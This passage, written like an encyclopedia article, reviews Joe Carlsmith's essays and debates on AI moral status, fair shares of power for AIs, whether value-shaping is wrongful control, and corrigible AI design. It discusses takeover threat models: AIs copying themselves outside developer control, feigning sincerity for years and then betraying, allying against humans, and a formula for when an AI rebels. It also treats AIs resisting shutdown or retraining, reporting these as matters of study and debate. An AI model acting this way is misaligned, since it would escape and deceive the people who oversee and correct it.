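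Carlsmith agreed that this was important but replied that the programmers could say the same about the rest of humanity. They could extrapolate only their own volitions, then share power if that turned out to be right and otherwise be glad they had waited.

Dai saw two differences. First, other people would not trust the programmers to resist corruption, reflect well and share power afterward, so a team that kept power for itself would invite conflict. Dai added that CEV is partly meant to avoid taking power away from people, whereas Carlsmith seemed to be talking about giving AIs more power than they already have. Second, the programmers have reason to distrust themselves, because individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone easily become overconfident or get stuck. Humanity as a whole is arguably the only group that has kept making philosophical progress.

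Another reader, Tamsin Leake, thought a small group could still defer to others once the extrapolation had begun. Dai answered that the group might not want to by then, since many apparent idealists in history had refused to give up power. A reader called mishka asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to find the right moral theory. Dai replied that AIs had no record in philosophy comparable to that of humans, though he would reconsider if that changed and he had some assurance that they weren't just optimizing to persuade people. He added that if morality is partly subjective, AIs might reach different conclusions no matter how good at philosophy they became.

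Dai's argument about the danger of conflict also applies to AIs with enough power to resist, since they would have reason to distrust humans who shut them out. And CEV includes infants and people too weak to threaten anybody, so fear of conflict can't be the whole reason for including humans. The point about taking power away is stronger, but if AIs have nothing only because humans never let them own anything, the present distribution is a poor guide to what is fair.

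If we distrust ourselves, we have reason to consult many minds, perhaps including AIs, but we don't have to give them all equal control. Dai's concern about irreversible gifts therefore justifies caution about handing over distant galaxies, but not denying AIs all influence merely because they want different things. To that extent, the parity argument still holds.

A reader of Carlsmith's next essay applied similar reasoning to debts. The reader argued that if an AI is happy overall to exist, its makers have already done it a favor. If they later learn that they owed it more, they can compensate it, but they may never recover resources they gave away by mistake. The reader also asked why existing AIs should receive further help when countless possible AIs never get to exist. The argument for waiting suits some debts better than others. An employer can repay withheld wages with interest, but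 nobody can give a prisoner back the years spent in jail or compensate an AI that its makers have deleted. In cases like these, makers who wait to find out what they owe can lose the chance to provide it.

### Votes for copies

Tailcalled's objection about mass-produced beings applies to votes as well as to boundaries. If an extrapolation base has *N* other members and gives everyone equal weight, an AI that makes itself into *k* identical minds controls a share of

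*k* / (*N* + *k*)

8 billion AI copies would have half the influence alongside 8 billion humans, and 72 billion would have 90%. Counting strength of feeling as well as numbers, as Yudkowsky proposes, would not solve the problem, because his scheme still gives more weight to views that more individuals share.

One remedy would be to give all copies of an AI a single share. But copies that live apart for years may come to differ as much as siblings do, and a single share would then look unfair. Leake suggested weighting each being's wishes by the influence it would have had if nobody had grabbed power unfairly. This would discount copies that an AI made to outvote everyone. But somebody would have to decide what counts as unfair, and an AI might make billions of copies just to get its work done. Carlsmith says the details of empowering AIs become difficult fast, and refers readers to 2022 work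 on the subject by Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Copying is a serious problem for the rule of one mind, one vote, but societies could still give AIs some influence under a different rule.

### What AIs might gain by cooperating

Tolerance has practical advantages too. Free societies attract people, and secure boundaries save the resources that conflict would waste. Carlsmith gives the example of the many European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. Scott Alexander personifies this kind of strength as Elua, "the god of flowers and free love", whose enemies keep having unfortunate accidents. In Yudkowsky's view, niceness is just one more goal that a powerful agent might or might not have, rather than a source of strength. Carlsmith points out that cooperation has often helped people survive and prosper, which is partly why humans came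 to value it.

Carlsmith acknowledges that many of these benefits depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. Yudkowsky expects either AIs or humans to end up with all the power. But Carlsmith thinks power may be more evenly balanced during crucial earlier stages, and he wants AIs to have a reason, in advance, to help bring about a future in which they get a fair share.

Some invented numbers show how a fair share might help. Say an AI has a chance *p* of winning a fight with humans, the fight would destroy a fraction *d* of everything, and both sides simply want as many resources as possible. The AI does better with a peaceful share *s* than by fighting if

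*s* > *p*(1 − *d*)

If *p* is 40% and *d* is 25%, the AI can expect 30% from fighting, so it gains from peace if its share is above 30%. Humans can expect 45% from fighting, so they gain from peace if the AI's share is below 55%. The more a fight would destroy, the more room there is for a deal. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant notes that many social scientists regard war as usually costly, which gives AIs a reason to compromise.

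An AI with no share of power has little to lose by trying to seize it, so even a 5% chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes AIs that want different things from the people who can alter them or shut them down at any time. Such AIs might try to escape by copying themselves to computers outside their developers' control, or they might ask for legal rights. If the law offers them a real prospect of getting some of what they want, escape becomes less attractive.

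The balance may not last. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95% later, fighting is worth about 71% of everything to it, and a share that once satisfied it may no longer be enough. An AI with modest wants might still keep the peace, but one that always wants more would need some other reason to do so.

### Why cooperation might stop paying

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes listed several reasons for doubt, without taking a firm side. An AI that cares only about the distant future can keep its promises when a good reputation is useful and break them when it can get away with it. A rival that sincerely respects norms gives up those chances to break promises, so, other things equal, the ruthless AI will have more influence over the future. Byrnes does not think powerful AIs have to be ruthless, and offers humans as a counterexample, but he worries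 that the ruthless ones might win.

Attacking may also become much easier than defending. Byrnes suggests that tiny machines that ignore boundaries might be easier to build than machines that respect them, or than any defense. In the example above, if a fight destroyed only 2% of everything and the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it would accept only a deal that gave it more than 93%.

Byrnes then points to two ways AIs differ from human rivals. First, an AI could gain allies by seizing more computer chips and running more copies of itself, while a person has to be charming or cooperative, or share the spoils. Second, an AI might have the patience to act sincere for years and then betray its friends the moment circumstances change. Few people can do this, because most are sincere out of innate social drives, and the exceptions tend to be impulsive.

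AIs could perhaps trust one another by exchanging the code that determines how they behave, but Byrnes wondered how an AI could prove that the code it sent was really its own. Shulman replied that they could do without such proof, because two AIs could openly build a third from scratch to carry out their deal, then take turns handing it small amounts of their resources (an idea Dai credited to Tim Freeman). Each party can stop as soon as the other misses an installment, so if each installment is 1% of what a party owns, neither risks much at any step. The third AI could also check the other two's secrets without passing them on.

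This answer is ingenious, but it may help AIs deal with one another more than it helps humans deal with AIs. Both parties have to understand the third AI well enough to know that it will faithfully enforce the agreement. Humans who can't identify an AI's goals would have trouble checking the third AI too, especially if an AI did most of the work of building it.

Humans would have less to fear if AIs did not side with one another. Matthew Barnett, who responded to Carlsmith's essay on Hanson by comparing AIs to clever people with no urge to band together, argues that an AI plotting a takeover has to tell others, any of whom might expose the plan. He adds that an AI trained to catch deception has no strong reason to join the deceivers just because they are also AIs, and that even copies of one model might not act as a single agent. However, a commenter in a discussion of Hanson's *Why Not Wait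 On AI Risk?* argues that AIs with different goals could still find it natural to combine against humans, much as European colonizers took land from native peoples while fighting one another. A device like Shulman's would make it easier for the AIs to divide what they took.

Another reader of Carlsmith's essay, Seth Herd, warned that tolerance can get you killed if others don't return it. An AI that wants your backyard may behave well until it is strong enough to take the land. Carlsmith's conditions already exclude aggressors, and he accepts that liberalism needs hard power to defend itself. But a rule that admits only peaceful AIs is of limited use until people can tell which AIs are peaceful. Until then, it would be prudent to give AIs only as much influence as humans could survive losing.

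Herd thinks the first developers of AGI will put the question off, since it is much easier to build an AI that does what people mean, and checks with them when unsure, than to work out an ideal ethics and build that in. If they succeed, the AI may never ask for a share of anything, because its developers will have chosen what it wants.

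## Whether shaping an AI's values is wrongful control, 2024 to 2026

A rule about leaving peaceful AIs alone does not settle which values developers should give an AI. Two days after "Being nicer than Clippy", Carlsmith took up this problem in *On the abolition of man*, which approaches it through a short book by the Christian writer C. S. Lewis.

### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis holds that cultures everywhere have recognized one objective morality, which he calls the Tao. He expected science to master human nature as it was mastering everything else. But each new power over nature also gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. Eventually one generation, or a few hundred planners within it, could decide what everyone after them will value. Lewis calls these planners the conditioners.

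Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thinks they used to answer to the same morality they were teaching. A Roman father who sincerely tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country is passing on what he takes to be the truth. If the father believes nothing of the kind, and merely finds it useful for sons to think so, he is treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chicks. Lewis's argument comes to this:

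1. Anyone who shapes another person's values either follows a standard that binds them both or imposes his own will.
2. Without an objective morality, no such standard exists.
3. So people who deny objective morality and shape later generations are tyrants, whichever values they choose.

Carlsmith takes this seriously because people who learn to align powerful AIs could end up as conditioners. The programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes look rather like conditioners. Consulting everyone alive would help only to a limited extent, since people alive today may be a tiny group compared with everyone who comes later. And many people who work on AI risk are moral anti-realists, as Carlsmith tentatively is.

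### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith thinks Lewis has a point if the Tao exists. People who lost sight of it might do terrible things with their power, and he wants humanity to be able to notice if moral realism is true. But Lewis says almost nothing about what to do if it is false. A world without objective morality would be frightening, but that is no evidence that we don't live in one. Believing in the Tao would not help a tyrant's subjects, and a tyrant who thinks he has moral authority may be harder to correct.

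Lewis's argument also condemns many people besides the conditioners, including ordinary parents. If there is no Tao, parents who teach their daughter to share have imposed their will on her too, since she might otherwise have grown up to despise charity. Carlsmith admits that anti-realists have trouble here. You can help a paperclip maximizer see which plan yields the most paperclips without interfering with its values, but persuading it to care about happiness instead looks like merely altering it. A small child doesn't yet have settled values that her parents could consult.

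His first reply separates creating someone from changing someone. In his example, a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is very glad to be alive. You haven't brainwashed Alice, because she never existed. If she did exist, breaking into her house and rewiring her brain would be different, because you would be overriding wishes she already had. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in saying that our influence on future generations nearly always works like diverting the boulder, in that it changes who will exist. He concedes that it is hard to build a whole ethics on this distinction.

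Carlsmith's second reply is that a being created for its values can still be free. In his example, a machine can make either joy or paperclips, and he creates Bob because he knows Bob will use it to make joy. Bob can still deliberate for as long as he likes, nobody coerces him, and he makes joy because he prefers it. Similarly, if you learned today that some powerful being had created you for your present goals, you would be as able to quit your job as you were yesterday. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can have causes and still be free. Someone who rejects it will say that Bob is unfree because his choice has causes, but by that reasoning everyone is unfree, whether or not conditioners shaped their values.

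This reply shows that having a maker does not make Bob a slave, but it does not show that his maker acted well. Someone could create a Bob who loves nothing more than fetching her slippers, and he would be free in the same sense. Carlsmith recognizes this problem, since he imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself and still counts that as tyranny. A reader of the essay suggested that Bob would be freer if he could understand that someone had given him his values and could then reject them. That seems right, but developers who built such an AI could no longer rely on it to keep the values they gave it.

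Lewis also thinks that conditioners who deny the Tao will have nothing to guide them. They cannot appeal to duty when deciding whether to preserve the sense of duty, he argues, because "Duty itself is up for trial". Carlsmith answers that people who could make themselves love cruelty can refuse because they love kindness now. In August 2024 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a test for anyone who believes that nothing matters without moral realism. A fairy offers you $100 if realism is true, but if it is false she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent people alive. If nothing mattered without realism, you would have nothing to lose by accepting. Almost anyone would refuse, so their concern for those people doesn't depend on a theory of what morality is.

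The fairy example shows that anti-realists can have values, but not that they may impose them on others. To judge when influencing others is acceptable, Carlsmith relies on ordinary norms. Under these norms, it matters whether people consent to the influence, understand it and can walk away, and also what method is used. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by operating on his neurons. A realist needs these norms just as much, since knowing the moral truth would not entitle anyone to force it on other people.

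### Is training more like creation or brainwashing?

People accused of wanting to brainwash AIs often answer that they are making Bob instead of Alice. Carlsmith thinks this might be fair if somebody wrote an AI from scratch and got it right the first time. In practice, developers train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an existing model to make the behavior they want more likely. If the model acquires values partway through training and wants to keep them, it is in the same position as Alice asleep in her house.

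Carlsmith asked Patel to imagine waking up as the prisoner of Nazi children who are training him to be a good Nazi. Patel objected that a model starts out more like a toddler and becomes clever only as training proceeds, so it may never hold an adult's opposing values. He compared the model to a child raised in a religion who later wants to become more devout. Carlsmith agreed that this could happen. Much of his hope is that developers never face an AI that is already sophisticated and already disagrees with them.

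The order in which an AI acquires good values and the ability to object therefore matters ethically as well as for safety. If the values come first, the AI may welcome later corrections. But this is weak evidence of consent, because its trainers also produced that attitude. A religious upbringing raises the same problem, though a child can usually leave the religion as an adult.

Carlsmith thinks forcibly changing a mind is sometimes right. Suppose you see a Nazi about to shoot five children, and your only weapon is a dart that will permanently make him kind. He would never agree to this, even on reflection. Carlsmith says you may fire the dart, and should choose it over a bullet if you have both, but you may not fire it at a law-abiding neighbor who stacks paperclips in her backyard. By analogy, developers may be justified in altering an existing AI so that it respects other people's boundaries,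 especially if they have no other safe and peaceful option. Once those boundaries are secure, they have a much weaker case for turning the AI into an ideal servant if it would rather stay as it is.

This is the most useful distinction in the essay, but it is hard to apply. The Nazi already has his gun out, while a developer usually has only a model's odd behavior in a test to go on and may not know whether the model would ever attack anyone.

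Even a developer who could create Bob outright would owe him something. Bob might regret existing, or dislike the values he was given. He might be glad to be alive and still have a claim to resources or rights that his maker has not provided. Other people might reasonably object to his creation, and his maker might have misjudged what he would do. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark about AIs that matter morally: "I'm not ready to be a father." Carlsmith doesn't say how much a maker owes, but he wants humanity to become far wiser before it makes irreversible choices about the future.

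If we don't try to influence the future's values, other people or chance will determine them. Carlsmith sees no reason to think other people have a better right to decide, and nature left to itself produced smallpox and dementia. He also says that humans are part of nature, so whatever we choose is also a product of nature.

### Hawk and dove

Carlsmith (2024) finished the series on 18 June with *Loving a world you don't trust*. After writing at length about the dangers of control, or "yang", he was afraid of overcorrecting. He recalled the World War II memorial in Washington, where each of about four thousand gold stars represents a hundred American dead, and argued that some things are simply bad and that people sometimes have to fight them.

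Carlsmith accepts much of deep atheism's mistrust of nature and of intelligence, but he doesn't think mistrust requires coldness. You can love your five-year-old son without letting him manage your money. Presumably someone could care about an AI in the same way and still keep safeguards in place. Carlsmith says the right amount of control depends on the case, gives no formula for it, and admits that he leaves many of the hardest questions unaddressed. The essay would therefore give little help to a developer who has to retrain a reluctant model.

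In the interview, Patel said alignment sounded to him like enslaving a god, though he could see that the alternative might be giving up control. Carlsmith denied that these are the only options. He said AIs might turn out not to be moral patients, or their work might involve none of the suffering and lack of consent that slavery does. But he pointed out that developers treated AIs as property by default, and that none had officially said when this would change.

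Patel suspected a bait and switch in arguments for alignment. He said everyone agrees that AIs shouldn't kill people, but some advocates of alignment really want to stop history from drifting away from their values, which he compared to Stalin's fear that capitalism would creep back. Carlsmith agreed that discussions of alignment mix these two goals, which "Being nicer than Clippy" had already separated.

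Patel also compared safety testing to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign, which invited criticism of the regime and ended in a purge of the critics. Researchers similarly give an AI a fake chance to rebel and watch what it does. Carlsmith was disturbed by how easily such comparisons come to mind. Patel then suggested, on the other side, that this discomfort may be as misleading as environmentalists' distaste for nuclear power, which set back the fight against climate change. Carlsmith answered with the example of Timothy Treadwell's bears, which mattered morally but were still deadly, and said that people have to be "hawk and dove both".

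The comparison with Mao is unfair if a lab only tests whether its AI would attack people, because Mao punished people for their opinions. It becomes fairer if the lab also retrains every model that objects to how it is treated.

In a lecture at Stanford on 1 October 2024, Carlsmith said that current training treats AIs in ways that people would find repugnant if done to humans, and that solving alignment would not change this. He thinks AIs may at some point become moral patients, which would create a strong objection to treating them this way. He also said that some intentional influence on the values of future agents is acceptable. These claims are compatible, but together they mean that developers have to say which kind of influence they are using and what justifies it.

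### A plan for obedient AIs

By 2025 Carlsmith was working on how to make AIs safe in practice. His essay "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?" responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and that such AIs will lead to catastrophe once they are powerful. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, and he grants for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an AI pursues long-term goals with enormous power.

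But Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build that kind of AI. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so good that it can safely run everything without correction, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect values but doesn't take over. Carlsmith aims for something close to the second, an AI that follows instructions safely and turns down opportunities to seize power.

Such an AI would judge actions as well as results. A person who refuses to lie won't tell one lie today even to prevent five tomorrow, though someone who wants to minimize the number of lies in the world might. In the same way, the AI Carlsmith describes would obey an instruction to shut down, even though shutting down would stop it from obeying later instructions.

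Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind can work even if they aren't exactly right. An image classifier can recognize nearly all cat photographs without sharing our idea of a cat. If you asked it to produce the most catlike image possible, small differences between its idea and ours would matter much more. Refusing to seize power is more like recognizing cats, because the AI only has to classify certain actions as forbidden. An AI with a slightly inhuman notion of honesty might therefore still be honest in the cases that matter.

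Developers can also limit what an AI is able to do. Carlsmith lists four features of an AI's motives that affect whether it rebels: its ambition for power, its aversion to failing, its inhibition against the act itself, and its satisfaction with the best peaceful alternative. A simple formula, which is not his, shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, *A* the value to the AI of success, *F* the cost of failure, *I* its inhibition and *S* the value of the peaceful alternative. It rebels if

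*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

An AI might value successful rebellion at *A* = 100, with a fear of failure of *F* = 50, an inhibition against rebelling of *I* = 10 and a satisfaction with staying peaceful of *S* = 5. If its chance of success, *p*, is 20%, rebelling is worth −30 to it, so it stays peaceful. If *p* is 90%, rebelling is worth 75, so it rebels. Restricting the AI's options keeps *p* low. As *p* approaches 1, fear of failure stops mattering, and only inhibition and satisfaction can restrain the AI. Treating it well could raise *S*, as could offering it a fair share.

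Carlsmith sees two main weaknesses in relying on inhibition, and both also weaken the case for boundaries. An AI that will not lie may find a way to take power without lying, and a large enough gain may outweigh its inhibitions. Making the inhibitions very strong could leave the AI too cautious to be useful, so he advises against absolute prohibitions. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives, and he hopes that somewhat less capable AIs can help researchers find a better method first.

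The plan fits part of what Carlsmith wrote in 2024. He still doesn't want a dictator, and he points out that even an AI with perfect long-term goals might take over to achieve them. Obedience is harder to reconcile with the earlier essays. He counts resisting shutdown or changes to one's values as "rogue" behavior, but he also observes that humans generally resist death and brainwashing without trying to kill everyone. The peaceful paperclip collector would refuse the dart, and in 2024 he thought her refusal deserved respect.

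Carlsmith openly compares these AIs to servants restrained by their own motives instead of by chains and cages, then sets the ethical questions aside. Shaping AIs this way could fall under his exception for cases with no other safe option, as a temporary measure while nobody can tell a peaceful AI from a dangerous one. If it were permanent, it would produce the ideal servant he warned against. The essay gives no test for when an AI should gain the right to refuse alteration, and without one a temporary measure could easily become permanent.

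### Writing Claude's constitution

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced on 3 November that he was leaving the grantmaker where he had worked since 2019. He would start in mid-November at the AI company Anthropic, helping to design the character of its model, Claude. He then helped write Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026.

Carlsmith (2026) gave the talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* at Yale Law School that March, speaking only for himself. He defined an AI constitution as a description of the values and behavior that an AI's makers intend it to have. Developers can show the document to a model as instructions, but he thinks its more important use is in creating and grading the data that train the model. He warned against reading too much into the word "constitution", since the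 document may be more "a guide to raising the model" than a law for the model to follow.

That puts the company in the position of Lewis's Roman father and raises the question of whether it follows the standards it teaches. Carlsmith said that, ideally, all training and use of a model would be consistent with its constitution. A company that met this ideal would be constraining itself as well as its AI, which is some protection against treating the AI as Lewis's poultry-keeper treats his birds. This would not satisfy Lewis, because the company would still have written the standard.

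Carlsmith also argued that publishing a constitution lets outsiders see what a company is trying to make its AI do, tell intended behavior from mistakes, and object. This makes the company more accountable to humans. It does not amount to consent from the model, but it lets the public argue about whether the company is asking its AI for peaceful conduct or for servitude. For now the public can judge this only in part, because Claude's constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline production models and not necessarily to others, such as models for research or internal use.
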